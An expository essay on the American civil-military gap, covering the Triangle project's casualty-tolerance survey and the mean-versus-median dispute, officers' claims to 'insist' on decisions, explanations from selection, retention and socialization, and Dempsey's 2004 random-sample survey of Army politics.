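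Feaver and Gelpi drew most attention to the public's answers. The number of casualties that respondents said they would accept averaged in the thousands, even for a mission in Congo. Yet large majorities of both military and civilian elites agreed that the American public would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. Henry Kissinger, whom Lacquement quotes, said in 1999 that "America now is not willing to take any casualties". Feaver and Gelpi called the belief in a casualty-shy public a myth.

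The mean is a poor way to summarize answers like these because a few very large answers can distort it. Suppose that 95 people answer 100 and five people answer 100,000. The mean is 5,095, and the median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 100. If one of the five changes her answer to a million, the mean rises to 14,095 and the median is still 100.

The real question encouraged such answers because it gave the figure of 400,000 for World War II. In a sample of 1,001, one person who repeats that figure adds about 400 to the average, which is more than the officers' average for Congo. Seventeen such people would account for nearly all of the public's average of 6,861. The difference between officers and influential civilians over Congo is even more sensitive to extreme answers, since a single civilian who answered 137,000 could have produced it. The difference over Iraq is less sensitive,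 since it would take more than 20 civilians answering 400,000 each to produce it.

In the newspaper, Feaver and Gelpi printed the averages but not the medians, and asked readers to interpret the averages "in general terms". They did not predict that most Americans would abandon Congo on the day the death toll reached a particular number, and they acknowledged that guessing how one would react differs from seeing actual body bags. Still, they thought differences this large between the groups were surely significant.

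Louis Klarevas, a scholar of international relations at New York University, criticized them for this in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006), an exchange with Gelpi and their co-author Jason Reifler. He took his figures from Feaver and Gelpi's own book. For Iraq, the median number of deaths the public would accept was 500, and the most common answer was 100. Only 46 percent would accept more than 500 deaths, and 25 percent would accept more than 5,000. These figures imply that, for the average to reach the well-known figure of about 30,000, the top quarter of respondents must have averaged at least 114,000 deaths, nearly twice the American toll in Vietnam. The average therefore mostly reflects that quarter's answers and is a poor measure of what the typical American would accept.

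Gelpi and Reifler replied that Klarevas had taken the average out of context and overlooked an extensive discussion in the book. This defense is fair, but many readers knew only the average. In April 2002 Nicholas Lemann reported in The New Yorker that a senior foreign-policy official in the Bush administration had mentioned the study approvingly. As an example of its findings, Lemann wrote that the public would tolerate thirty thousand deaths to keep weapons of mass destruction from Iraq. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq circulated that passage to its mailing list.

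The medians do not support Kissinger's view, however. Nearly half of the public said they would accept more American deaths than occurred in the Gulf War for a goal well short of self-defense. Feaver and Gelpi were right that many Americans would not give up at the first losses, but their larger numbers were poor evidence of it.

Polls taken during the Iraq war, which began in 2003, provided a rough check on these answers. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler asked whether people would tolerate set numbers of deaths, such as 500, 1,000 or 5,000, so that a few enormous answers could not skew the results. About 25 to 30 percent said they would tolerate at least 5,000, close to the share who had named more than 5,000 before the war. The wording had changed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the distribution of the original answers was more meaningful than their average.

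Researchers still disagree about why the public turns against a war. Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005), in *Success Matters*, argue that people tolerate deaths if they think a war is right and, above all, if they expect it to succeed. Klarevas objected that about 55 percent of Americans in June 2006 still expected success in Iraq, while around 60 percent disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Gelpi and Reifler answered that optimism had fallen by about ten points since October 2004, and disapproval had risen by about as much. These trends alone cannot settle the dispute, because the total number of deaths in a war can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that rises over the same period, including pessimism.

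### Why officers gave the lowest numbers

Two tests by Feaver and Gelpi did not support the idea that officers were cautious because they or their friends might be among the dead. If that were the reason, officers in combat roles should have accepted fewer casualties than those in support roles, but there was virtually no difference. Younger officers, who were more likely to see combat, should also have been more cautious than their seniors, but they were more tolerant of casualties.

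Differences in sex and age do not explain the gap either. Women and older people in the survey accepted fewer deaths, and the military has relatively few women and a lower average age. If only sex and age mattered, officers should have named higher numbers than civilians. Having a friend or relative in the military made people only marginally more averse to casualties.

Some of the gap reflects what officers thought the missions were worth. Many did not consider Congo vital to the national interest, and it makes sense to accept few deaths for a goal one does not value. Officers and civilians nearly agreed on Taiwan, which fits this explanation. But Feaver and Gelpi report that a significant gap remained after they accounted for such judgments.

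Feaver and Gelpi suggest that the rest of the gap may arise because officers feel a special responsibility for their troops. One less flattering possibility they raise is that senior officers may distrust political leaders and expect them to abandon the military once casualties mount. Somalia had given officers reason for this distrust. Feaver was on the National Security Council staff in October 1993, when 18 American soldiers died in a raid in Mogadishu, and he recalls that within 24 hours of the first ugly television reports, the staff realized the administration had lost the will to continue the mission. The public reacted less sharply. Bacevich cites the book's figures, which show support for the operation falling from 43 percent to 36 percent in a month, but he doubts that the drop was as minor as Feaver and Gelpi suggest.

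Senior officers may also have come to see casualties as proof of failure, whatever an operation achieves. Feaver and Gelpi call this a "zero-defect mentality" and hold civilian leaders partly responsible for it. Lacquement writes that any death in the services, in peace or war, brings an automatic investigation and a presumption that somebody made a mistake, so commanders go to great lengths to avoid one, and junior officers learn that their superiors expect low-risk behavior.

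The survey provides much stronger evidence against self-preservation than for any one of these other explanations over the rest. Feaver and Gelpi arrived at distrust and fear of failure largely by eliminating alternatives. The question is also ambiguous in a way that would particularly affect officers' answers. An officer who answered 284 for Congo may have meant that the goal was worth no more than 284 lives, or that a competent operation there should lose no more than that. The second answer would be a professional estimate and little evidence of the officer's preferences.

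These explanations have different remedies. If officers fear that politicians will desert them, a president can reassure them by publicly committing to a mission. That does little about a promotion system that punishes every loss, and nothing for officers who think the mission is a bad idea.

Caution about casualties can change what an operation achieves. In Bosnia, according to Feaver and Gelpi, avoiding American casualties became an explicit goal on a par with restoring peace, so the peacekeepers did not aggressively pursue war criminals. Lacquement quotes Admiral Leighton Smith, who had commanded the force, as saying he would have told politicians that arrests would get people killed. Smith imagined having to explain to a soldier's mother in Kansas why her son had died.

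Lacquement objects only to part of this. He thinks officers should candidly predict how many soldiers will die, since that takes military expertise, but that civilian leaders should decide how much weight to give those deaths and judge how the public will take them. He reads Smith as saying what the public *ought* to accept, and he warns that talk of casualties can hide other objections to a mission. Such talk is hard to challenge, because no politician wants to argue that a general cares too much about his soldiers' lives.

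### Veterans in office and the start of conflicts

All of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick*, looked for the same gap in what the United States had actually done. They reasoned that veterans think like officers, so a government with more veterans should act more as officers would like. They compared the presence of veterans in the political elite with how often the country initiated the use of force and how far it escalated.

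Feaver and Kohn report in The National Interest that since 1816 the United States has been less likely to initiate force when more of its political leaders were veterans. They say this relationship is statistically stronger than those for many other factors known to influence the use of force. Bacevich reports that governments with many veterans also used more force once they had decided to fight. Officers favored this pattern in the survey.

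For the first three quarters of the twentieth century, members of Congress were more likely to have served in the military than Americans of similar age. This gap narrowed after the draft ended, and by the mid-1990s veterans were less common in Congress than in the general population. If the pattern held, Feaver and Kohn expected the United States to keep intervening often.

The link between veterans in office and the use of force is a correlation, though, and large wars themselves produce veterans who enter politics over the following decades. A country that has just fought a large war may avoid another because it is tired, in debt or short of enemies, whoever holds office. The share of veterans also changes slowly, so nearly two centuries of data contain only a few real rises and falls. Over the same period, the United States grew from a minor power into a superpower. Statistical controls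 can account for some of these influences, but only those that researchers can measure.

If veterans restrain the government, we would expect those in Congress to vote differently from other members, but earlier research did not find that they did. *Out of the Service, Into the House*, a later study of legislators, cites work by William Bianco in which military service had no apparent effect on voting. Feaver and Kohn acknowledged in The National Interest that the decline in veterans had not yet changed how Congress voted. Veterans might still restrain the government from within the executive branch, or by keeping proposals from reaching a vote, but this would need separate evidence. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) still calls the effect of military experience on political elites "a central puzzle".

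The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the pattern, at least as Feaver and Gelpi describe it. Senior officers appeared reluctant, and the most hawkish members of the government were civilians who had not served. One more case is weak support for a claim about two centuries, but Iraq was the first large test after the survey, and officers and civilians took the positions the survey would have predicted.

### Advise or insist

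The Triangle researchers also asked officers what the military's proper role was in decisions about using force. Officers could say that the military should advise, that it should go further and advocate a position, or that it should insist. A majority of the elite officers chose "insist" for several important matters:

- setting the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may open fire;
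- developing an exit strategy;
- deciding which kinds of units to use, such as air or naval forces.

Feaver and Kohn considered this a departure from the traditional understanding of civilian control, in which officers advise, argue hard in private if they disagree, and then carry out whatever civilians decide. They concluded that officers were reluctant to accept that civilians have a right to be wrong. They traced this attitude to Vietnam, which the military still blamed on civilian micromanagement and the generals who had gone along with it.

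The finding is more troubling because officers claimed a stronger voice in the decisions where their preferences differed from those of civilians. Civilians limit an operation largely through the rules of engagement and the choice of units, both of which were on the list, and officers disliked limits. In terms of the theory of shirking, officers had more to gain from getting their way and believed less strongly that the decision belonged to someone else.

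Nearly half of the officers surveyed said they would leave the service if "senior uniformed leadership" failed to "stand up for what is right in military policy". About a quarter said they would leave if gay people were allowed to serve openly.

Many of the officers whom Feaver and Kohn briefed rejected this reading of the results. They argued that civilian leaders knew less and less about military affairs and could not be trusted to decide wisely. They also thought that the country's worst disasters, especially Vietnam, might not have happened if senior officers had spoken out. Many cited *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster's history of the Vietnam decisions. They read it as showing that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, should have insisted that the president follow their advice and resigned in protest if he would not.

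Feaver and Kohn replied that these officers had misread the book. McMaster told them that he faulted the chiefs for failing to give the president their best military advice, not for failing to insist on getting their way. The objection also supports Feaver and Kohn's interpretation more than it undermines it, because officers who defend a duty to insist and resign are disputing that there is anything wrong with their questionnaire answers, not that they meant them.

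Feaver and Kohn argued that the American military has no tradition of resigning in protest and rejected the idea as early as 1783, when George Washington faced down officers at Newburgh, New York, who wanted the army to march on Congress or go on strike. Union officers in 1862 could not announce that they had joined to save the Union and would quit rather than free the slaves. Feaver and Kohn also argued that threatening to resign gives officers leverage over civilians, who would respond by promoting only those who never object, making generals more compliant when officers want them to be franker.

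They made a less persuasive case against the idea that officers know best about technical matters, which gives the items on units and rules of engagement much of their appeal. They cited the political scientist Eliot Cohen, another contributor to the project, who argued that democracies have done well in war when civilian leaders questioned their officers closely and sometimes intervened in technical decisions. If Cohen is right, officers may not insist on getting their way even on technical matters.

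The two survey items are still weaker evidence than Feaver and Kohn claimed. An officer may "insist" on an exit strategy by pressing for one in every meeting or by refusing to plan without it, and only the second takes a decision away from civilians. The item on leaving the service is also ambiguous. Hardly anybody favors leaders who fail to stand up for what is right, and standing up can mean giving honest advice, which is all McMaster asked for. An officer who said he would leave may have been complaining about timid generals rather than elected civilians.

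The most senior officers whom Feaver and Kohn briefed agreed with them. One said that mid-level officers seemed to think generals could insist on things in the Oval Office, and that "that is not how it works at that level". Some of the officers who chose "insist" may therefore have been answering without experience of advising at that level.

*Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (Feaver and Gelpi, 2013) reports that 93 percent of the elite officers considered civilian control in the United States "absolutely safe and secure", compared with 59 percent of the civilian elite. A majority of officers also wanted the military to insist on certain decisions, so many must have held both views. By civilian control they probably meant that the military would never seize power or openly defy an order, a much lower standard than Feaver and Kohn applied.

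## Explaining the gap: who joins, who stays and what service changes

By the late 1990s, about two thirds of senior American officers called themselves Republicans, while civilians were evenly split. According to Blankshain, establishing a fact like this requires only accurate data, but showing that military training and experience made officers Republican also requires a way to separate possible causes. The Triangle researchers had good data on the partisan gap but much less evidence about its causes.

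The remedy depends on what causes the gap. If officers differ from civilians because of who signs up, a new curriculum at the war colleges will do little to narrow it. If service changes people, recruiting a wider range of them will have a limited effect, because the new recruits will change too. And if officers kept the same opinions while the parties changed their positions, the military may have little to fix.

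### Comparing like with like

Officers' opinions may differ from civilians' simply because officers are a different mix of people. Feaver and Kohn report in The National Interest that the up-and-coming officers in the Triangle survey were disproportionately male, white, Catholic and highly educated. Any opinion that varies with sex, race, religion or education would therefore differ between officers and civilians, even if military service had no effect on it.

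Suppose that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women agree with a statement, among both officers and civilians. Suppose also that men make up 90 percent of the officers but only 60 percent of the civilians. Then 58 percent of officers agree (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40), compared with 52 percent of civilians (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). The six-point gap comes entirely from the larger share of men among officers.

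Most real gaps are only partly a composition effect. Suppose 68 percent of male officers and 48 percent of female officers agree, while the civilians' answers don't change. The officers' score rises to 66 percent and the gap to 14 points. If a researcher recalculates the officers' score as if only 60 percent of them were men, it falls to 60 percent. That leaves a gap of eight points between officers and civilians of the same sex, and the other six points are a composition effect. Regression, the usual statistical tool for this, makes similar adjustments for several traits at once.

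The military's makeup explains some of its differences from civilians. In a 2006 comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, David Rohall and colleagues traced part of the gap to the large majority of men among the cadets, according to *Officers and Civilians*, the study of Canadian military college graduates. Makeup can also hide a gap, as it did in the Triangle survey's casualty question. A mostly male group would be expected to accept more deaths than civilians, but the military group accepted fewer.

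A composition effect is still a real gap for a president. In the example, 66 percent of his officers agree with the statement, and he has to work with those officers even though the figure would be 60 percent if more of them were women. The adjustment is useful because it shows how much he could expect commissioning more women to narrow the gap, in this case from 14 points to eight.

The result also depends on which traits a researcher adjusts for. Joining the army doesn't change a person's sex or place of birth, but it might change their politics. *Officers and Civilians* cites work by Morten Ender and colleagues in which the apparent influence of military culture on some attitudes weakened after they adjusted for political ideology and religious affiliation. We would expect this if conservative and religious people were more likely to join. But if service had made some of them more conservative,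 adjusting for ideology would have removed part of the effect of service.

### Two readings of the Triangle data

Feaver and Kohn controlled for demographic traits and still found differences between officers and civilians. They took this as a sign that the military may attract and promote a certain kind of officer. That is a reasonable guess, but the remaining gap could reflect anything they did not measure, including changes that military service made in ordinary recruits.

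Szayna and his colleagues at RAND seem at first to contradict Feaver and Kohn. According to RAND's summary of their reanalysis, a variety of differences between military and civilian respondents "mostly disappeared" when the researchers turned to attitudes that bear on civilian control and military effectiveness. The researchers had set aside opinions on general matters and looked at the ones that could affect how the government makes and carries out defense policy. The summary describes this change of subject, not the effect of controlling for age, sex and education.

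Szayna and his colleagues identified five areas of the policy process where officers and civilians could disagree: assessing threats, providing resources, designing and creating forces, maintaining them, and employing them. They then compared military and civilian elites in each area, and separately on civilian control of the military. Comparing elites with elites partly controls for education and occupation, since both groups consist largely of educated people in responsible jobs.

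They also looked at what lay behind people's answers. Most opinions that mattered for effectiveness seemed to depend more on how respondents saw foreign policy and the military threat to the country, and officers and civilians largely agreed on both. The exceptions were personnel questions that involved the military's own customs, such as whether gay people should serve.

So the two claims conflict less than they appear to. Officers can differ from similar civilians on religion, sexuality and party, as Feaver and Kohn found, and still agree with them about which countries are dangerous. The studies still disagree about the use of force. Feaver and Gelpi found that officers would accept far fewer casualties in Iraq than influential civilians who had never served, and that they disliked limits on an operation once it had begun. Those differences fall under RAND's category of employing forces,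 in which Szayna and his colleagues saw no general divide. Some of the disagreement may come from method, because the casualty averages depend heavily on a few enormous answers. Some of it is a judgment about how large a difference must be to affect policy, which the survey can't settle.

The disagreement over civilian control has a different source. Feaver and Kohn were alarmed by how many officers thought the military should "insist" on certain decisions. That number would be just as high if civilians agreed with the officers, but a study of differences between the two groups would then find none.

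Some evidence of such shared error comes from students. *The Civilian-Military Gap and Professional Military Education at the Precommissioning Level* (Snider, Priest and Lewis, 2001), which grew out of a Triangle project paper, compared future officers at the academies and in ROTC with graduating seniors at civilian colleges. It found no significant gap between them, but serious misunderstandings of proper civil-military relations in both groups. If principals and agents share a mistaken view of who should decide, they have no preference gap, but their agreement does not make civilian control safer.

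### Who joins

Many scholars in the 1990s blamed the gap on the end of the draft in 1973. According to *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Kohn and Ricks, among others, argued that the all-volunteer force drew disproportionately on the more conservative part of society. A London School of Economics blog article (LSE 2022) calls this the selection hypothesis and says that voters associate national defense with the Republican Party, so people who already lean Republican are the most likely to volunteer.

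Chatagnier and Klingler (2023), in *Would You Like to Know More?*, note that studies from the Vietnam era found no significant difference between veterans' political attitudes and the public's, whereas more recent studies suggest that they may now differ. This is broadly what we would expect, because a draft takes in many people who would never have volunteered, so a drafted force should resemble the country more closely. But the parties' positions on defense changed over the same decades, and comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of ending the draft.

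The evidence on recruits gives the hypothesis much less support. For the Triangle project, the sociologist David Segal and his colleagues studied entry-level enlisted personnel using surveys of high school seniors who expected to enter the military. *Soldiers of the State* (Hooker 2003), an Army colonel's rebuttal of the alarm over civil-military relations, reports their main finding that the share of these students who called themselves Republicans never exceeded 40 percent between 1976 and 1999, and fell considerably after 1991. They were also less Republican than classmates bound for college. If volunteering alone produced a Republican military, the effect should have appeared among these students, since they are the people who fill most of the ranks.

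Officers join by a different route, though, and nearly all of them go to college first. Hooker thinks their politics partly reflect the social group they come from, which is mostly white, college-educated and Christian, with above-average incomes. This explanation combines a composition effect with a selection effect. It can't explain the whole gap, because differences remained after Feaver and Kohn controlled for demographic traits, and because officers already came largely from this group in 1976, when only a third of senior officers were Republicans.

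Feaver and Kohn also point to the 1980s, when more young people identified as Republicans and expressed interest in joining, during Ronald Reagan's military build-up. The dates fit some officers better than others. Majors at a staff college in 1998 had usually served 10 to 14 years, so they had joined in the middle of Reagan's presidency. Carpenter found that majors leaned further right than more senior officers, as we would expect if a Reagan generation were moving up through the ranks.

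But the party figures that started the argument concern older people. In the 1996 wave of Holsti's survey, 67 percent of the officers were Republicans. Holsti found many of his officers at the National War College, where students are mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels with about 16 to 22 years of service. Those who answered in 1996 had joined between about 1974 and 1980, so nearly all of them were in uniform before Reagan took office, and teenage enthusiasm for him cannot have drawn them in.

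The officers of 1996 belonged to the first generation to join without a draft, so the selection hypothesis remains possible. The officers who answered Holsti's survey in 1976 had mostly joined in the 1950s, when a young man might take a commission to avoid being called up as a private. But people who join for that reason tend to leave when their obligation ends. Colonels in both 1976 and 1996 had chosen to stay for two decades, so the two groups differed less in this respect than the end of the draft might suggest.

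### Who stays and who rises

The politics of an officer corps can change because people with some political views leave sooner than others, even if new officers are a perfect cross-section of the country and nobody changes their mind. Hooker remarks that the Republican Party's reputation for supporting military pay, quality of life and a strong defense matters to people inclined to join, and even more to those who decide to stay.

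A small difference in the rate of leaving adds up over a career. Suppose that half of all new officers are Republicans, and that officers pass four points at which they may leave or fail to win promotion. At each point, 80 percent of the Republicans and 67 percent of the others continue. After four rounds, 41 percent of the original Republicans remain (0.8⁴) and 20 percent of the rest (0.67⁴). Republicans then make up 67 percent of the officers who remain, which is the share Holsti found in 1996. A promotion board could contribute to this shift without asking about anyone's politics if it favored traits that happen to be more common among Republicans.

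The calculation shows only that differences in retention could produce a gap this large. If Republicans were 40 percent of new officers instead of half, they would have to be three times as likely as everyone else to reach senior rank, which is harder to believe. And a difference in retention explains a *rise* over 20 years only if retention became more partisan during that time.

Feaver and Kohn offer some support for the mechanism. They report that opinion gaps with the civilian elite were smaller among the lowest-ranking officers than among senior ones, and they link this to selective promotion. Snider and his colleagues' finding that cadets and civilian students hardly differed is consistent with this. However, their study covered only American society and its culture, military professionalism, and civil-military relations. It did not cover party affiliation, so cadets could have been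 far more Republican than other students without affecting the result.

A gap that grows with rank has at least two other explanations. Service may have changed the senior officers, or they may have joined in a different era, already holding different views. In Carpenter's figures, though, the ideological gap with civilians was widest among majors and narrower among the colonels and generals above them. The pattern may therefore hold between cadets and career officers but not at every rank, or for some opinions but not others.

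Policy disputes could also affect who stays. Some officers told the Triangle researchers they would leave if gay people were allowed to serve openly. If they had left, the remaining officers would have been closer to civilian opinion on that question, and the government would have narrowed the gap just by overruling the military.

### What service changes

Armed forces work hard to turn civilians into soldiers, and this probably changes some of what recruits think. Hooker traces the military's values to the need to get people to face death under orders. Units that manage this put the group above the individual. They also punish lying, debt or adultery more severely than civilian society does, because such conduct can break up a small group of armed young men under stress. On this account, the gap comes from the work itself, and a country that wants an effective army has to accept part of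 it.

Armies also cultivate loyalty among their members. *Officers and Civilians* cites experiments by Kraus and Paetzel (2024) in which soldiers favored their own group about as strongly as members of any natural group that researchers have measured. But the experiments do not show that soldiers who favor one another are hostile to civilians or disagree with them about policy.

*Officers and Civilians* reports a study by Haltiner and Weibull (2007) of cadets and civilian students in 11 European countries, Turkey and South Africa. The difference between the two groups varied by country and depended more on national culture than on military institutions. Another study in the same review found that most European cadets leaned right, though to varying degrees and with exceptions such as Poland. Militaries may therefore share a tendency to attract or produce conservatives, but its strength depends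 on the country.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. The LSE article says that people who have served differ systematically in their politics from those who have not, but that the reason is less clear. Service could make people more conservative, but it could also moderate conservatives who volunteered. In that case, selection would open the gap and socialization would partly close it, so a modest difference between veterans and civilians in a survey would be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

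Combat may also make veterans less hawkish. *The more combat experiences that veterans endure* (Dolan 2020) describes research finding that, among American veterans who expressed regret about their time in the military, those with more combat experience had less hawkish views on foreign policy. This would help explain why veterans in the Triangle survey shared officers' caution about using force. However, people form regret afterward, and someone who has come to oppose a war has more reason to regret fighting in it, so the causation could run either way.

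Other research finds that military service shapes values less than earlier experiences do. Sabeti's *When it comes to elevating violence what comes first* summarizes a 2022 survey of young men in Thailand by Elin Bjarnegård and colleagues. They found that childhood experiences of violence contributed to patriarchal values, but later experiences in the military did not. They were testing the idea that armies instill such values, and their result counts against it, at least for young men in Thailand.

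Formal education is the part of socialization that a government controls most directly. Feaver and Kohn complained that the academies and war colleges failed to give officers a coherent understanding of American society or the tradition of civilian control, and in some cases accentuated the differences between officers and civilians. They wanted civil-military relations taught at every level, from the academies to the short courses for new generals. Snider and his colleagues' finding partly supports this criticism. Cadets misunderstood civil-military relations, but so did civilian students with no military education, so the academies had failed to correct a common error but probably had not created it.

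Feaver and Kohn's other proposals suggest that they were unsure what caused the gap. They wanted to expand ROTC regardless of how many officers each program produced, which would change who joins. They also wanted to extend a Marine program that placed promising officers in civilian workplaces for a year, which would change how service affects people. Addressing both possible causes was sensible given the evidence.

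### Vietnam and the parties

A person can become a Republican because their opinions change or because the parties do. Feaver and Kohn, citing a project paper by the political scientist Michael Desch, attribute part of the officers' shift to the aftermath of Vietnam and to Democrats abandoning the military while Republicans embraced it. An officer who wanted a strong defense throughout could have supported either party in 1965, but would have had a clearer reason to choose the Republicans by 1985.

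Unlike the others, this account explains why officers' party identification moved so much more than their other opinions in Holsti's surveys. If the military had been filling up with conservatives, or turning officers conservative, the two should have moved together.

It also avoids a problem of timing, since the officers of 1996 could have changed parties after they joined. It is harder to say how many did. Heidi Urben, an Army officer who later surveyed her colleagues, found that party affiliation was fairly stable, which suggests that many had chosen a party before joining.

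Comparing officers with civilians who held the same views on defense would be one way to test this account. If the parties' movement is the main cause, both groups should have become Republicans at about the same rate. If officers did so at a much higher rate, something about military life or military careers must have added to the effect.

Hooker portrays officers' choice of party as ordinary self-interest, because one party offers better pay and bigger budgets. Feaver and Kohn had heard this defense before and considered it irrelevant, because civilian leaders would distrust a partisan military whatever its reasons. They are right about the consequences, but officers' reasons still help predict whether they will change parties. Officers who chose a party for its defense budget are more likely to switch when that budget changes than officers who chose it for its position on abortion.

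### The interests of the organization

Officers' preferences may also come from the organization they work for. Fighting wars gives an army a claim to money, promotions and prestige, so its leaders would seem to have a reason to favor fighting. This makes the caution of officers in the Triangle survey puzzling. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* considers the possibility that officers have strong incentives to promote the use of force, but that these are muted where civilian leaders can punish them for botched operations. If so, military caution results from civilian oversight and might disappear in countries where oversight is weak.

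In the Triangle survey's questions on casualties, officers in combat roles were no more cautious than other officers, which gives little support to the usual explanation that combat teaches caution. Senior officers were more cautious than junior ones. They are much further from the fighting than a captain is, but they have more to lose from a failed operation.

This possibility complicates the theory of shirking, which treats an officer's preferences and the penalty for disobedience as separate. If officers dislike small wars partly because civilians punish failure in them, the penalty has already shaped the preference. A survey would show that officers are more cautious than civilians, but if the government responded by relaxing its oversight, officers might become bolder.

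Organizational interest explains some survey items much better than others. It gives officers an obvious reason to want control over the rules of engagement and the choice of units, since those decisions affect their autonomy and their chance of success. It does not explain their answers on whether the Bible is the literal word of God.

### What stronger designs can identify

Nearly all of this evidence compares people who served with people who did not, at one point in time, and even a careful comparison of this kind can settle little. *Officers and Civilians* compares military college graduates with Canadians of similar education, controlling for age, province, place of birth and Indigenous identity. The graduates leaned slightly further right and put more weight on personal responsibility, but the difference was too small to matter for civilian control. The authors acknowledge that they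 can tell little about what the colleges themselves contributed, because they had no sample of officers who attended civilian universities and joined directly. Those officers chose the same career but did not attend the colleges, so comparing the two groups would come closer to isolating the effect of the education.

A draft lottery deals with selection by setting the order of call-up at random. In December 1969 the United States did this for young men by drawing birthdays. Men with early and late numbers were alike on average before the drawing, so any lasting difference between large groups of them must be an effect of the numbers they were given.

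Suppose that 40 percent of men with early draft numbers serve, while 20 percent of men with late numbers volunteer. Years later, 44 percent of all the men with early numbers call themselves conservative, compared with 42 percent of all those with late numbers. An early number therefore raised the rate of service by 20 percentage points and the rate of conservatism by two. If service explains the whole difference, it raised conservatism by 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points among the men who served only because of their number.

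That condition matters because a man with an early draft number might enroll in college to avoid the draft, or turn against the war while waiting to be called up, and either could change his politics even if he never served. The result also applies to reluctant conscripts, most of whom spent a short time in the enlisted ranks. It would be good evidence on whether military service in general changes political views, but weak evidence on how 20 years of service affects the views of a volunteer who becomes a colonel.

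Panels, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, are better suited to officers. If 50 percent of a class of cadets hold some view on arrival and 55 percent hold it at graduation, the class has changed. Civilian students also change in college, so researchers need a second panel for comparison. If the civilians go from 50 percent to 48, the academy's apparent effect is seven points. This estimate assumes that, without the academy, the cadets would have changed as the civilians did, and it is distorted if researchers lose track of cadets who drop out.

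In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed different cohorts of cadets in 12 Army ROTC battalions, asking them to weigh the protection of civilians in war against military advantage and the safety of their own troops. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave civilians higher priority than those who leaned Republican, and part of this difference survived long exposure to military training, including training in restraint. Because the researchers compared cohorts, some of the apparent effect of training could reflect differences between the classes or certain cadets leaving the program. Still, the finding matters for the preference gap because it links party to a decision that officers make. If training does not fully remove the difference, the partisan make-up of the officer corps could affect how it fights.

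Socialization is especially hard to measure with a questionnaire because cadets know what their instructors want to hear, and a cadet who has learned the right answer looks the same as one who believes it. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), a preprint based on a survey of 1,470 West Point cadets, used a list experiment to try to get around this. Researchers show half the respondents a list of, say, four harmless statements, and show the other half the same list with a sensitive one added. They ask only *how many* statements each person agrees with, so nobody has to admit agreeing with the sensitive one. If the average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement.

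The preprint found that cadets did not adhere to any single conception of professionalism, whether Huntington's, Janowitz's or another. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2021) surveyed 1,468 West Point cadets for *What Makes a Military Professional?* and point out that few studies had directly examined officers' norms, although theories of civilian control had relied on those norms for decades. If the academy was teaching a single conception, cadets had not yet adopted it. But both works describe cadets partway through their training, and an officer's views may settle only after several years of commanding soldiers.

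By the arithmetic above, retention could account for much of the partisan gap among senior officers, but it is the hardest of these mechanisms to study because surveys of officers reach only those who stayed. To measure the effect of leaving, researchers would have to survey an entering class and follow its members for 20 years, including those who resign.

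## Surveys of the wartime force, 2004 to 2014

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, nearly everything researchers knew about the military's politics came from officers at its most selective schools. Inbody (2009), in *Grand Army of the Republic or Grand Army of the Republicans?*, complains that people often quoted the Triangle results on senior officers as if they described the whole military. Jason Dempsey, an Army infantry officer and doctoral student at Columbia University, had the same complaint. He worked through the Army bureaucracy until it let him draw names from its personnel database.

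### A random sample of the Army

Dempsey mailed a survey of 81 multiple-choice questions to randomly chosen soldiers in the spring and summer of 2004, according to Columbia Magazine's *You and Whose Army?*. He later explained the method to Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog about polling. He left out generals and command sergeants major because there were too few of them to keep their answers confidential. He also left out soldiers in combat zones and the newest privates, who move too often to reach by mail. He received 1,189 replies, a response rate of 45 percent, and weighted them to match the make-up of the Army in February 2004.

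That is a respectable rate for a military survey. DMDC's *December 2004 Status of Forces Survey of Active-Duty Members* (2005), from the Defense Department's survey office, reports a weighted rate of 39 percent. Dempsey's exclusion of soldiers in combat zones is a less serious flaw than it sounds, because units were rotating so quickly that 376 respondents, nearly a third, had already served in Iraq or Afghanistan.

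Dempsey asked soldiers to place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The table combines the figures he gave Mystery Pollster with those in *Private Opinions*, his 2008 article in The New Republic. The civilian figure comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and excludes veterans.

| Group, 2004 | Conservative |
|---|---|
| Majors and above | about two thirds |
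| All officers | 63% |
| Career soldiers (officers and enlisted) | 40% |
| Enlisted soldiers | 32% |
| Civilians | 37% |

Officers made up about 14 percent of the Army, so about 36 percent of the whole Army was conservative (0.14 × 63 + 0.86 × 32), one point below the civilian figure. A survey of the war colleges alone would have shown an ideological gap of about 30 points.

A simple random sample of this size would contain only about 166 officers, about 70 of them majors or above. The margin of error would be around seven points for all officers and 11 for the senior ones. The 31-point difference between officers and enlisted soldiers is far too large to be chance, but the small difference between senior officers and all officers could be. These figures are therefore weak evidence that conservatism rises with rank among officers.

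Officers were more often white than enlisted soldiers, came from better-off families and had all been to college. Dempsey found that officers were still significantly more likely to call themselves conservative after he controlled for factors such as race and gender, so demographic differences between the two groups explain only part of the difference in their politics.

But the word "conservative" was a poor guide to what officers wanted. Many who called themselves conservative gave moderate answers about spending on Social Security, health care and education, and about gun control, affirmative action and women's place at work. A third of the officers whose answers to such questions were consistently liberal still called themselves conservative. Dempsey suspects that the label is partly a cultural norm among officers. This helps explain how officers in the Triangle survey could call themselves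 conservative and oppose banning books. It also means that a gap in ideological labels probably overstates the gap in preferences. Still, officers were less willing than enlisted soldiers to spend money on social programs.

### The missing Democrats

The figures on party are less certain, because the Army did not allow Dempsey to ask about party affiliation directly. According to Columbia Magazine, he could infer it from soldiers' other answers "with a great degree of certainty". He estimated in The New Republic that 43 percent of the Army identified with one of the two major parties, compared with 65 percent of Americans. About two thirds of officers did, much like civilians, but only 37 percent of enlisted soldiers.

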